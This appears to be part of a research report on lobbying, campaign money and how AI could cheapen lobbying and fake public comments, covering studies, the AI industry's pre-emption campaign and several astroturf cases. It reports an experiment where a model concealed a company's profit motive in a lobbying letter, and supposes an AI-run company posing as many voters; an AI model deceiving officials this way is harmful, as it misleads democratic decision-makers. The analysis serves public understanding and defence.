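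Studies of votes may also miss money's influence, because most bills die in committee before anyone votes on them. There is less evidence about regulators. Ansolabehere and colleagues mention a study of decisions on whether to protect American industries from cheap imports. It found that an industry's total PAC contributions typically made no difference to its chances of getting protection.

### What investors think a friendly politician is worth

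A company's share price reflects what investors expect politicians to do for it, including quiet help that never reaches a vote. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch used share prices in a study that they summarise for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Drawing on nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies over more than three decades, they compared companies that had backed the winner of an almost tied race with companies that had backed the loser. Luck largely decides such races, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Their share prices moved almost identically after the election. A second test, which used betting odds during Senate campaigns, gave nearly the same result.

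This result still leaves room for influence. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch can rule out only an average benefit of more than 0.3% of a company's value for each extra winner it backed. For a company worth $10 billion, 0.3% is $30 million, and its PAC could have given that winner at most $10,000. The researchers accept that contributing might still be profitable for the company. It would not be profitable for the employees who fund the PAC with their own money, which helps to explain why PACs stay small. An AI-run company with no managers and no human shareholders would have nobody to ask for such money, so it would have to rely on lobbying and independent expenditures.

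*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013) used a similar design and found a very different result. After close special elections, companies that had backed the winner outperformed those that had backed the loser by 1.7% to 6.8% of their equity value. Special elections, which fill seats vacated between regular elections, are rare, so a few unusual races could produce a figure like this. The larger study deserves more weight as a guide to the average, but it can't rule out that some seats are worth that much to some donors.

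Investors also seem to value lobbying more than contributions. According to *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions*, share prices did not visibly react when courts and regulators changed the rules on corporate giving, although the decisions affected hundreds of millions of dollars. But according to *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby*, when Congress tightened the rules on lobbyists in 2007, shares in firms that lobby fell by 0.7% over three days and 1.4% over 21 days, compared with their expected returns. The credit crisis was beginning at the same time, and adjusting for general market movements may not remove all of its effect.

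### Returns on lobbying

In 2004 Congress gave multinational companies one year to bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of the usual 35%. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, by Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, compared the tax that companies saved with what they had spent lobbying for the provision. It found a return of more than $220 for every $1, or 22,000%, which is the figure people quote most often. According to a newspaper report quoted in Tax Research UK's *22,000%*, 93 large firms spent $283 million and saved more than $62 billion. The drug company Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby* (2009).

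The calculation attributes the whole tax break to lobbying, which is right only if Congress would never have passed it otherwise. Many legislators wanted the money back in the country and sold the break as a way to create jobs, so some version might have passed anyway. The calculation also assumes that without the break, the companies would have brought the same profits home and paid 35%, but the law let them leave the profits abroad untaxed. And it covers a case where lobbying succeeded, while an average return would have to include the money companies spent on tax breaks that failed. Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knows whether the return is normal, because it is usually impossible to estimate what lobbying gained.

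Still, lobbying can pay off even if it has only a small effect. With $62 billion at stake, the $283 million spent on lobbying would have paid for itself if it had raised the chance of the tax break by about half a percentage point.

A broader study, *Lobbying and Taxes*, covered all American firms with public accounts and found that those that lobbied more in one year paid lower effective tax rates in the next. A 1% increase in lobbying spending was associated with a rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower. That relationship can't hold for large increases, since a 30% increase would then cut the rate by 15 to 48 points. Firms may also lobby more when they expect, or are already negotiating, a tax change they would have got anyway.

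Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, tried to avoid the bias towards successes by starting from every energy policy in the bills before Congress in 2007 and 2008, apart from spending bills. She tracked policies rather than bills because one bill can contain several policies, and a policy can die in one bill and pass in another. Only 45 of the 538 policies became law. She grouped the main energy lobbies into four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) and estimated a model in which each coalition decides how much to spend for or against each policy, knowing that the others will do the same.

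Lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by an average of only 0.05 percentage points. Yet the coalitions that lobbied earned a net return of 137% to 152% on their spending, because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a coalition. When coalitions lobbied on both sides of a policy, about 20% of their effect cancelled out.

This return depends partly on the model's assumptions. Disclosure reports give only each firm's total spending, not what it spent on each policy, so Kang assumed that each coalition spends until its last dollar just pays for itself. In her estimates, spending ten times as much also only about doubles the effect. Early spending is therefore very profitable, but a coalition that doubled its budget would lose money on the extra. This partly answers Tullock, because lobbying can be profitable without being worth expanding.

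Her estimates also suggest that stopping a policy is easier than passing one. With no rivals lobbying, $3 million spent in favour raised a policy's chance by at most 0.05 points, while the same sum spent against it cut the chance by up to 1.2 points. The second effect is uncertain and could be zero, and the gap disappears when she uses a different formula for how spending affects a policy's chance. But there are other reasons to think that blocking is easier. Kang describes a project in which the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues chose 98 policy issues at random and interviewed the main advocates on each. They found that lobbying had little effect overall, but that money helped modestly when the people spending it were defending the status quo. A new policy has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and its opponents can stop it at any of these stages.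 In one test on the 2009 climate bill, summarised in Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*, lobbying by companies that expected to lose from the bill was significantly more effective than lobbying by those that expected to gain.

Kang warns against concluding that a ban on lobbying would change nothing. Her list includes only policies that someone had already introduced. Lobbyists may have kept others from being introduced, and disclosure reports don't record bills that were never written.

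### Meetings and connections

People need an official's attention before they can persuade them. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether donors get more of it. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group asked 191 congressional offices, all of one party, to meet about a dozen of its local members. All the prospective attendees had given money to some political campaign. The researchers randomly chose 64 offices to receive an email calling the attendees "active political donors", while the email to the other 127 called them "concerned constituents".

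Offices that knew about the donations were not much more likely to grant a meeting. About 48% did, compared with 43% of the rest. But they were more likely to offer a meeting with someone senior. Of the offices that knew, 12.5% (eight offices) offered the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% (three offices) of the rest. Counting other senior aides as well, the figures were 18.8% and 5.5%.

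Because of random assignment, friendship between donors and legislators cannot explain this difference, as it can in most studies. The email did not claim that the attendees had given to the legislator, so the offices may have been thinking of future gifts as much as past ones. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that the offices might also have taken the mention of donors as a sign that the group was serious about the issue. The experiment provides little evidence about decisions, because only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and the bill never came to a vote. The study was also small and covered only one party and one issue.

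Professional lobbyists also sell access, and some of it depends on particular politicians. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen followed lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists brought in fell by about 24% and did not recover. Their skill and knowledge had not changed, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi similarly found that lobbyists tend to follow the politicians they know. For example, when a legislator moves from a health committee to a defence committee, a connected lobbyist becomes more likely to start working on defence.

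Both studies measure what clients will pay for, and clients may overestimate what they get. *The Market for Political Influence* cites evidence that companies with political connections win more government contracts and face gentler regulation, but connected companies are also often large and well run, which may explain some of these advantages.

Connections are the part of lobbying that software is least able to replace. An AI system can write a briefing for almost nothing, but it has never worked with a senator's chief of staff. It could hire somebody who has, at the same price other clients pay.

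### Do the rich usually get their way?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 national survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a policy change, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question they estimated the views of Americans at the middle of the income scale and at the 90th percentile, who stood in for the rich, and recorded which side the main interest groups had taken. Once they accounted for the views of the rich and the positions of the interest groups, the views of average citizens had almost no measurable influence. A change happened about 45% of the time when about four in five affluent people favoured it, compared with 18% when only one in five did.

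News reports took this to mean that the United States was an oligarchy. Critics pointed out that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell statistically which group the government is following and can make a small advantage look like total control. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data and found that the two groups wanted different outcomes on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The rich got their way on 53% of those, and the middle class on 47%. Gilens and Page replied that counting narrow disagreements hides what happens when the groups differ strongly.

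The study also doesn't measure spending. Affluent people vote more, know more politicians and resemble them more closely, and any of these might explain why governments agree with them. The study therefore offers weak support for Pistono and Yampolskiy's assumption that a tiny minority can reliably get the laws it wants. Even when the affluent strongly favoured a change, it failed more often than it succeeded. Gilens and Page's evidence better fits the idea that rich people are good at blocking changes they dislike, which would be enough for an automated actor trying to prevent new rules on AI.

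### What would change if lobbying became cheap

All of these findings concern human spenders. AI might change the result by making the work cheaper. The calculation that a profit-seeking manager would do, written as a formula, gives a first idea of how much that matters:

net gain = change in probability × value of the policy − cost

Suppose a policy would be worth $500 million to a company, and spending $1 million on lobbying would raise the chance of its adoption by half a percentage point. The expected gain is 0.005 × $500 million, or $2.5 million, which leaves a net gain of $1.5 million after the cost of lobbying. If AI cut that cost to $100,000 without making the lobbying less effective, the net gain would rise to $2.4 million.

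The bigger change is in which policies are worth lobbying on. Lobbying with this effect breaks even on a policy worth $200 million if the lobbying costs $1 million, and on one worth $20 million if it costs $100,000. There are presumably many technical rules, procurement standards and exemptions worth less than $200 million that hardly anyone outside an industry follows. Because fewer people watch these decisions, each attempt might also shift the outcome more than it would on a famous bill.

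A campaign that pays off on average can still be a bad bet for an actor with little money. Raising the chance of success by half a percentage point changes the outcome of only one campaign in 200. A company would have to run about 140 such campaigns to have an even chance of changing at least one outcome, which would cost $140 million at the old price and $14 million at the new one. Only a rich actor, or one that can pool money with others, could afford that many campaigns.

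The formula also leaves out opponents. Economists represent rivalry with Tullock's contest model, in which each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If one side puts in effort *x* and the other *y*, the first wins with probability *x* ÷ (*x* + *y*). An extra unit of effort from the first side raises that probability by *y* ÷ (*x* + *y*)². If the prize is worth *V* and a unit of effort costs $1, the first side keeps spending until *V* × *y* ÷ (*x* + *y*)² equals $1. If the rivals are alike, *x* equals *y*, and each spends *V* ÷ 4. For a prize of $100 million, each side spends $25 million, wins half the time, and ends up $25 million ahead on average. Both would be better off if they could agree to spend nothing.

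Now suppose the first side has an AI system and gets its effort for a tenth of the price, while the prize is worth the same to both. Each side still spends until the last unit of effort pays for itself, so the first side puts in ten times as much effort as its rival and wins 10 times out of 11. Both sides spend about $8.3 million, because the weaker side has little reason to fight for a prize it will probably lose. The contest would therefore look even to someone who read only the disclosure reports.

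If both sides get the AI system, each again wins half the time and spends $25 million, but officials receive ten times as much lobbying from each.

The 91% figure depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that AI makes all of lobbying ten times cheaper. If half the cost is drafting and research and the other half is people with connections, making the first half ten times cheaper only cuts the total to 55% of what it was, and the cheaper side would win about 65% of the time. The second is that ten times the effort counts for ten times as much. If the returns to extra effort diminish as fast as the returns to money do in Kang's estimates, the cheaper side would win about 66% of the time, even if all of the work is ten times cheaper. Her model differs from this one, so that is only a rough check.

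The model also applies when the sides have unequal stakes. If a rule would cost the public as much as it would earn a company, but the people campaigning against it bear only a tenth of that cost, the company again wins 91% of the time, even without AI. Cheap AI tools could narrow that gap, as Nay hoped, but people would still have to notice the rule first.

### The AI companies and the states

The AI industry's own lobbying, which people direct, is a recent test of these ideas. Many AI companies want federal *pre-emption*, a national law that overrides the states' AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025, and 131 enacted (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Companies say fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow.

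Federal reports give lobbying totals, not amounts for each bill, so nobody outside the AI companies knows how much they spent on any one bill. In 2025 Meta reported about $26 million of federal lobbying on all subjects, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. POGO reported that spending jumped in the third quarter of 2026. The industry gave far more to super PACs and dark money groups, but that money went into elections. The companies also disagreed with one another. In June 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws.

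That ban was the industry's first big test in Congress, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a large budget bill. If money determined votes, the result should have been closer, since the ban's supporters included some of the richest companies in the world. But the contest model includes only effort, and senators also had their own preferences. Governors and state legislators from both parties had objected to the ban, and few senators wanted to explain to voters why their state could not protect children from chatbots.

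The companies had more success with the White House. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that on 1 July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override state laws.

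Lobbying may not have caused these moves, because Trump has his own reasons to favour light regulation of AI, including competition with China. Lobbyists may have supplied the wording and the urgency for something the White House already wanted. The same uncertainty arose in Trump's first term, when energy companies that had given nearly $1 million to his campaign got policies they liked. Spenkuch told Kellogg Insight (2017) that Trump had supported the industry from the start of his candidacy, so nobody knows what he would have done without the donations.

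Pressure on the states worked in some places. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee unanimously but then died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on suits by Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. In Connecticut, CCIA opposed a broad AI bill and asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it.

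Congress moved away from what the industry had asked for. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan with a three-year freeze on state AI laws, down from ten years in the 2025 proposal. That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers of the largest models and would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan published a plan to rewrite that clause so that it would not override stricter state laws.

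The midterm elections had just given Democrats majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. It also cites a *Politico* report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, now asks for a "harmonized national approach" and told a panel on 1 December that pre-emption for its own sake is "not really an objective". CCIA's main argument for legislators is an estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate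 rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Legislators rarely have the staff to check such an estimate, and an AI system could produce a hundred of them in an afternoon, each for a different committee.

After more than a year of lobbying, the industry has no federal statute. A president can withdraw an executive order, and the trade commission's statement is still a proposal. Such gains can be fragile. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company, which makes most of the chips used for AI, sell H200 chips to approved customers in China. None of the approved chips had shipped by May 2026, and Nvidia has since halted the shipments. In November 2026 the Republican Speaker and the leader of the House Democrats both backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

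A pre-emption statute would be harder to undo, because the status quo would then favor the industry. To restore the states' powers, opponents would have to get a repeal through both chambers and past the president, while the industry would need to block it at only one of those steps. An expiry date removes much of that advantage, so it is one of the most important clauses in such a bill. Fiefia, though, told the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", and he thinks even the shorter freeze is too long because new risks could appear while the states were unable to respond.

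## Automated lobbying and mass public comments

How much AI could cut the cost of lobbying depends on which parts of the work it can do. A company that wants to influence the law has to find the relevant bills among thousands, estimate what each would cost it, draft its preferred wording, decide which officials to approach, write to them, and meet them. Most of this is reading and writing, which language models do cheaply. Meetings are harder to automate because they depend on whom the lobbyist knows.

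### Finding the bill and writing the letter

Nay's 2023 prototype used AI to find relevant bills and write lobbying letters. To test the first task, he gave a model the title and summary of a bill in Congress and a company's description of its business, and asked whether the bill could affect the company. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 got 75.1% of 485 cases right. Answering "no" every time would have scored 70.9%, or about 20 fewer correct answers, because most bills don't matter to most companies. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident. It rated its confidence above 90 out of 100 in 433 cases, and about a fifth of those answers were wrong. But OpenAI's previous model had scored only 52.2%, and Nay expected performance to keep rising.

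The model's first letter on behalf of the drug company Alkermes supported a bill that would make the government negotiate drug prices, and suggested only vague changes. Nay then told the model that the company wanted to maximise its profits, and not to reveal in the letter that this was the reason for the changes. The next letter praised the bill's aims and asked that negotiators take the cost of research into account, presenting the company's private interest as a public one.

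Nay's test is now mostly of historical interest. Companies that track legislation for lobbyists, such as FiscalNote and Quorum, sell assistants, built on newer models, that summarise bills, flag the ones that matter to a client and draft messages to officials. They don't advertise how often the assistants miss an important bill. But Nay's task was largely reading comprehension, which models have become much better at since 2023, so current models would almost certainly beat his result.

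Mistakes also matter less when letters take little time or money to produce. A human lobbyist who writes about an irrelevant bill wastes an afternoon, but an AI system could write about every bill that might conceivably matter, leaving officials' staff to work out which letters deserved attention.

### Amendments that nobody notices

A lobbyist can also offer an official the exact words to put in a bill. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argue in *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, published on Schneier on Security, that AI could help lobbyists most with this. They focus on what the political scientist Amy McKay calls microlegislation, small pieces of law that serve a narrow interest, sometimes without appearing to. Their example is a 2013 Massachusetts bill to restrict the commercial use of schoolchildren's data. Privacy advocates liked it, but a legislator had introduced it at the request of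 Microsoft's lobbyists, who wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms.

Sanders and Schneier describe how an automated system could produce such provisions:

1. A language model, trained further on past bills and amendments, writes a large number of small changes to a bill and predicts whether a reader would notice what each one does.
2. An economic model estimates how much money each change would make for the client.
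3. A model of the relationships between legislators, donors and interest groups suggests whom to approach and how, for example with a campaign contribution or an endorsement from an ally.

They wrote in 2023 that existing methods were enough to build each part, but that lobbyists' use of such a system was still hypothetical. The economic estimate looked the hardest because it requires turning legal wording into numbers a financial model can use.

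Their evidence for the last part comes from McKay's study of human lobbyists. She examined 564 amendments that the Senate Finance Committee considered for the Affordable Care Act in 2009, along with the positions and contributions of 866 lobbying groups. Some lobbyists' comments became amendments almost directly, and an amendment was more likely to pass if the groups behind it had given money to senators on the committee. The groups may have given to senators who already agreed with them, a problem that other studies of contributions share. An AI system can still use this pattern to predict which amendments will pass, but it might waste money if it used the pattern to decide whom to pay.

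Sanders and Schneier imagine a system that drafts millions of possible amendments. But a legislator still has to propose each one, and the 23 senators on McKay's committee already had about 25 amendments each. Automated drafting would therefore help a lobbyist choose better amendments more than it would help pass more of them in one committee. The larger gain would come from working in many places at once, because an AI system could follow fifty state legislatures and thousands of local councils, while a typical lobbyist concentrates on Congress or a single state. Sanders and Schneier note that a state or local seat often costs tens of thousands of dollars to win, so a modest donor can matter there.

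This kind of lobbying works only if nobody reads the amendment carefully, and AI also makes careful reading easier. A newspaper or a rival company could ask a model what every amendment to a bill does and who would profit from it. This helps only if the text is public before the vote. Two days might be enough for a model to analyze a 2,000-page bill, though it is far too little for a human reader. Sanders and Schneier recommend more time between an amendment and the vote on it, and fewer omnibus bills, which run to thousands of pages and which legislators feel they must pass.

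### Why access is the hard part

Sanders and Schneier say the AI tools they describe, which work for human lobbyists, cannot supply money or access to officials. An automated actor with a fortune would already have the money and lack only the access.

Former Senate aides brought in less lobbying revenue once their senator left office, which suggests that this is a real obstacle. Part of the reason may be trust. If a lobbyist gives an official a false account of a bill, the official can refuse to see her again, which could hurt her career. An AI system can reappear under a new name the next day, so officials have less reason to trust its promises, however well it writes.

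An AI system could hire someone with connections to an official, but it would be cheaper to pose as a large number of the official's voters, which requires no connections.

### Fake comments, with and without AI

People were faking public comments on a huge scale before language models could write good ones. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) puts the number of comments on net neutrality at more than 20 million.

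New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that most of the 2017 comments were fake. Broadband companies paid for a campaign to show public support for repeal. Contractors were supposed to find people who agreed, but most of them invented the consent and used people's names without their knowledge. On the opposite side, a college student used software to submit comments under made-up names. The attorney general did not find that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, since their money had passed through other firms before it reached those responsible. The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017, as its chairman had planned before the comments arrived, so the fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome.

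Those campaigns reused wording, which helps investigators find fakes. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, tested whether a language model could avoid this repetition. For *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*, he used a model to write 1,001 different comments on Idaho's request to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health care for people with low incomes. He submitted them to the federal government's website, where they made up more than half of all the comments on the request. He then told officials and withdrew the comments before anyone relied on them. People he asked to tell the AI comments from human ones did no better than chance. The experiment showed that AI-written comments could get into a federal docket, the official file on a proposal, but not that they could change a decision.

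In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell, sent more than 30,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators. Each email appeared to come from a citizen with a view on one of six issues, such as guns or health care. Students wrote some of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the rest. Legislators answered the AI-written emails less often, but the gap was under two percentage points. An office may answer an email it has hardly read, so the result shows that the AI-written emails passed for real ones, but not that they influenced legislators. GPT-3 was also a weak writer compared with current models, so the gap may well have closed by now.

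In both experiments, people gave the AI its task and chose the targets. People also directed every real campaign described below, and in most of them it isn't clear whether AI did any of the writing.

### The Southern California air rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7 to 5 to reject two rules meant to move households from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The rules would have set manufacturers sales targets for electric models, rising from 30% in 2027 to 90% in 2036, and charged them $50 to $500 for each gas appliance. The district estimated that the rules would eventually cut nitrogen oxides, which form smog, by six tons a day and prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

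Southern California's air district received more than 20,000 emails opposing proposed pollution rules before its board voted to reject them. An item on the board's agenda usually attracts only a handful. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick for the campaign. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra. Sempra owns the Southern California Gas Company, which publicly opposed the rules. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid or how much.

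The district's staff had become suspicious. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages came from one CiviClick address under different people's names, and that one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written. The shared address could be innocent, since a platform might send all its users' emails from one account. Staff then contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it.

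Five replies are too few to show how common the problem was, although news coverage has often cited these three denials. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised messages could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't random, because people who learn that a stranger has used their name may be more likely to write back. To estimate the share to within ten percentage points, the district would have needed about 96 replies, which would have meant contacting about 3,300 people at the same response rate. The district said it could not draw a definite conclusion about the whole batch.

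CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the newspaper that the people who denied sending messages might have forgotten, because nearly a year had passed. He has also said the company contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. That would mean about one in 25 of them sent a message, which is possible if the software made it easy.

**What AI did.** CiviClick did not respond to questions about AI before the *Los Angeles Times* published its investigation. Afterwards Clevinger said that AI had not written the letters in this campaign, although clients were using the AI tool in others. He would not explain how the company had produced the comments, citing confidentiality. Wilkins's *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* lists features that CiviClick advertises, including an AI message generator that varies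 the wording automatically. The company could have used the generator, but nobody outside it has shown that it did. A Sierra Club campaigner told Takemura that he doubts the denial and wants an official investigation. By mid-March 2026 no authority had announced one.

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said in a sponsored magazine article that CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference", but the article advertised his campaign and CiviClick's software, so he had a reason to exaggerate. He later told the newspaper that nearly 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had also opposed the rules. The gas company had been lobbying local officials for months, and one board member who voted against the rules cited the cost to households.

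The rules would have passed without the emails only if the emails changed at least two votes, since one switched vote would have made a 6–6 tie. That is possible, but the public record is not enough to tell. The board sent the proposals back to a committee and could still adopt them later, though it has set no date.

Even if every email was genuine, they were very weak evidence of public opinion. Twenty thousand people are about 0.1% of the district's population, and CiviClick chose whom to contact from its own database.

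### Three other campaigns

In a similar case in the San Francisco Bay Area at about the same time, the Common Sense Coalition, a project of the business group Bay Area Council, used the Speak4 platform to send members of the regional air board emails opposing new air pollution rules. Chevron and other oil companies belong to the council (Sierra Club, 2026). *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (Sierra Club, 2026) reports that the *San Francisco Chronicle* confirmed that at least ten of the emails were sent in people's names without their consent. Sierra Club is a party to the dispute, but the *Chronicle*'s reporting is independent of it. Speak4 advertises AI features, but nobody has established whether the campaign used them.

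*How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025) reports that the seven Forsyth County commissioners received between 1,000 and 1,500 nearly identical emails supporting a gas pipeline, by one commissioner's count. Some arrived at three in the morning, and one came from "sexdemon@mocospace.com". When two commissioners replied to the supposed senders, the constituents said they had not written the emails. A spokesperson for Williams, the pipeline company, said that residents had to send the messages themselves. But a Williams employee told the commissioners that people had opted in to messages about energy in general, and he did not confirm that everyone had agreed to the one about this pipeline. CiviClick, whose software sent the emails, described itself as only "a conduit".

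The commissioners, four Republicans and three Democrats, then voted unanimously for a resolution raising safety and environmental concerns about the project. One of them, Dan Besse, said the emails had not caused that result but had not helped. The resolution is only advisory, and a federal regulator decides on pipelines.

Some of the public comments opposing a $98 million solar project in Morrow County, Ohio, may have come from people who don't exist. According to Canary Media's *Are faked public comments about to tank an Ohio solar farm?* (2026), the developer checked the opposing comments and found at least 34 whose authors had apparently given a false name or falsely claimed to live in the county. Because the developer had an interest in finding fakes, Canary Media tried to confirm the names in public records. Ohio Citizen Action's *Fake Comments Are Threatening a $98 Million Ohio Solar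 Project* reports that Canary Media could confirm only one, and an email to that person bounced. According to Kowalski's *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments*, the state's siting board acknowledged the suspicious comments but still refused the permit because local governments opposed the project. Those governments may have heard from real residents.

| Campaign | What officials received | What checks found | Evidence that AI wrote it | What happened |
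|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California | Over 20,000 emails against limits on gas heaters | Two senders confirmed and three denied, of 172 contacted | None; the company denies it | Board rejected the rules 7–5 |
| Bay Area | Emails against air pollution rules | At least ten people had not consented | None; the platform advertises AI | Advocates asked prosecutors to investigate |
| North Carolina | 1,000 to 1,500 emails for a pipeline | Constituents denied writing to two commissioners | None | Commissioners voted unanimously for a critical resolution |
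| Ohio | Comments against a solar farm | At least 34 apparently false names or addresses | None | State refused the permit, citing local governments' opposition |

The number of messages seems a poor predictor of their effect. A thousand clumsy emails annoyed the North Carolina commissioners, who knew their voters well enough to write back, which larger agencies rarely do.

These are also only the campaigns that somebody caught, often because of a ridiculous email address or a name that appeared in no public record. A campaign that used a good language model, plausible names and sensible sending times might leave no such clues, so we don't know whether these four cases are most of what has happened or a small, careless part of it.

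### Why numbers matter when the law ignores them

Marcum and Paine explain that federal agencies can ignore the number of comments because the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs notice and comment, does not require them to consider it. But large numbers can influence a decision in at least three ways that the statute doesn't control.

Many decisions are political. The Los Angeles air board has elected and appointed members, some of whom will want to stay popular. Letters to a legislator are even more political, because legislators are supposed to care how many of their constituents want something.

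Large numbers of comments also use up officials' time. If a reader needs five minutes for each comment, 20,000 different comments take about 1,700 hours, or most of a year for one full-time employee. Identical letters take much less work. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often posts one letter to represent thousands of copies, and for one water rule it received 121,798 comments but posted only 2,095. A model that worded every letter differently would defeat this method. If it also gave every letter its own technical objection, the agency would have to work out which objections needed an answer.

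Finally, journalists report the comment totals. Until September 2026, almost anybody could inflate the totals on regulations.gov, the website where most federal agencies collect comments. Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe the loophole in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*. A commenter who attached a file could enter the number of people it represented, and the site added any number up to 999,999 to the public count. In July, Marcum and Haddad tested this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, and its count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

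News reports had already cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal research grants, although the site had posted only about 165,000. Marcum and Haddad also checked a random sample of 300 proposed rules to see whether others had used the loophole. Most of the counts looked normal, but a maintenance order for one type of Airbus aircraft had 656,575 comments received and four posted. This may have been a prank or a typing error, since it is hard to think of anyone who would gain from it.

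The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September and six days later relabeled the count to make clear that it includes unpublished comments. It did not correct the old totals. The question had let one person fake public interest with a single form, which was easier than using any AI system.

Genuine comments have multiplied too. Marcum and Paine found that regulations.gov published an average of about 46,000 comments a year from 2000 to 2007 and 1.5 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A few controversial proposals account for most of them. Much of this growth came before language models could write convincing letters, so a rising total is not by itself evidence of AI use.

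### Could agencies protect themselves?

Identity checks would stop the crudest fakes. If a website sent a confirmation link to each person named on a comment, and counted the comment only after that person clicked it, most of the emails that people denied sending would never have reached officials. This would be much more reliable than writing to 172 people after the vote. The Los Angeles district is considering a secure portal and human verification for all submissions.

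But each extra step discourages some real people from commenting. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* quotes a planning consultant, Kelly Hickler, who worries that people who fear a data leak will not comment. She suggests asking for something small, such as a postcode. That would keep out very few automated comments, because a program can easily enter a postcode too.

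A confirmation link also doesn't help if the people are real and willing. Suppose an AI-run company persuaded 20,000 residents to click "send" on letters it had written for them. They would all pass an identity check. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) argues that officials have long treated a well-argued letter as a sign that somebody cared enough to write it. Once AI can write the letter in seconds, officials can't tell from it whether the sender cares that much, even when the sender is real and agrees with every word.

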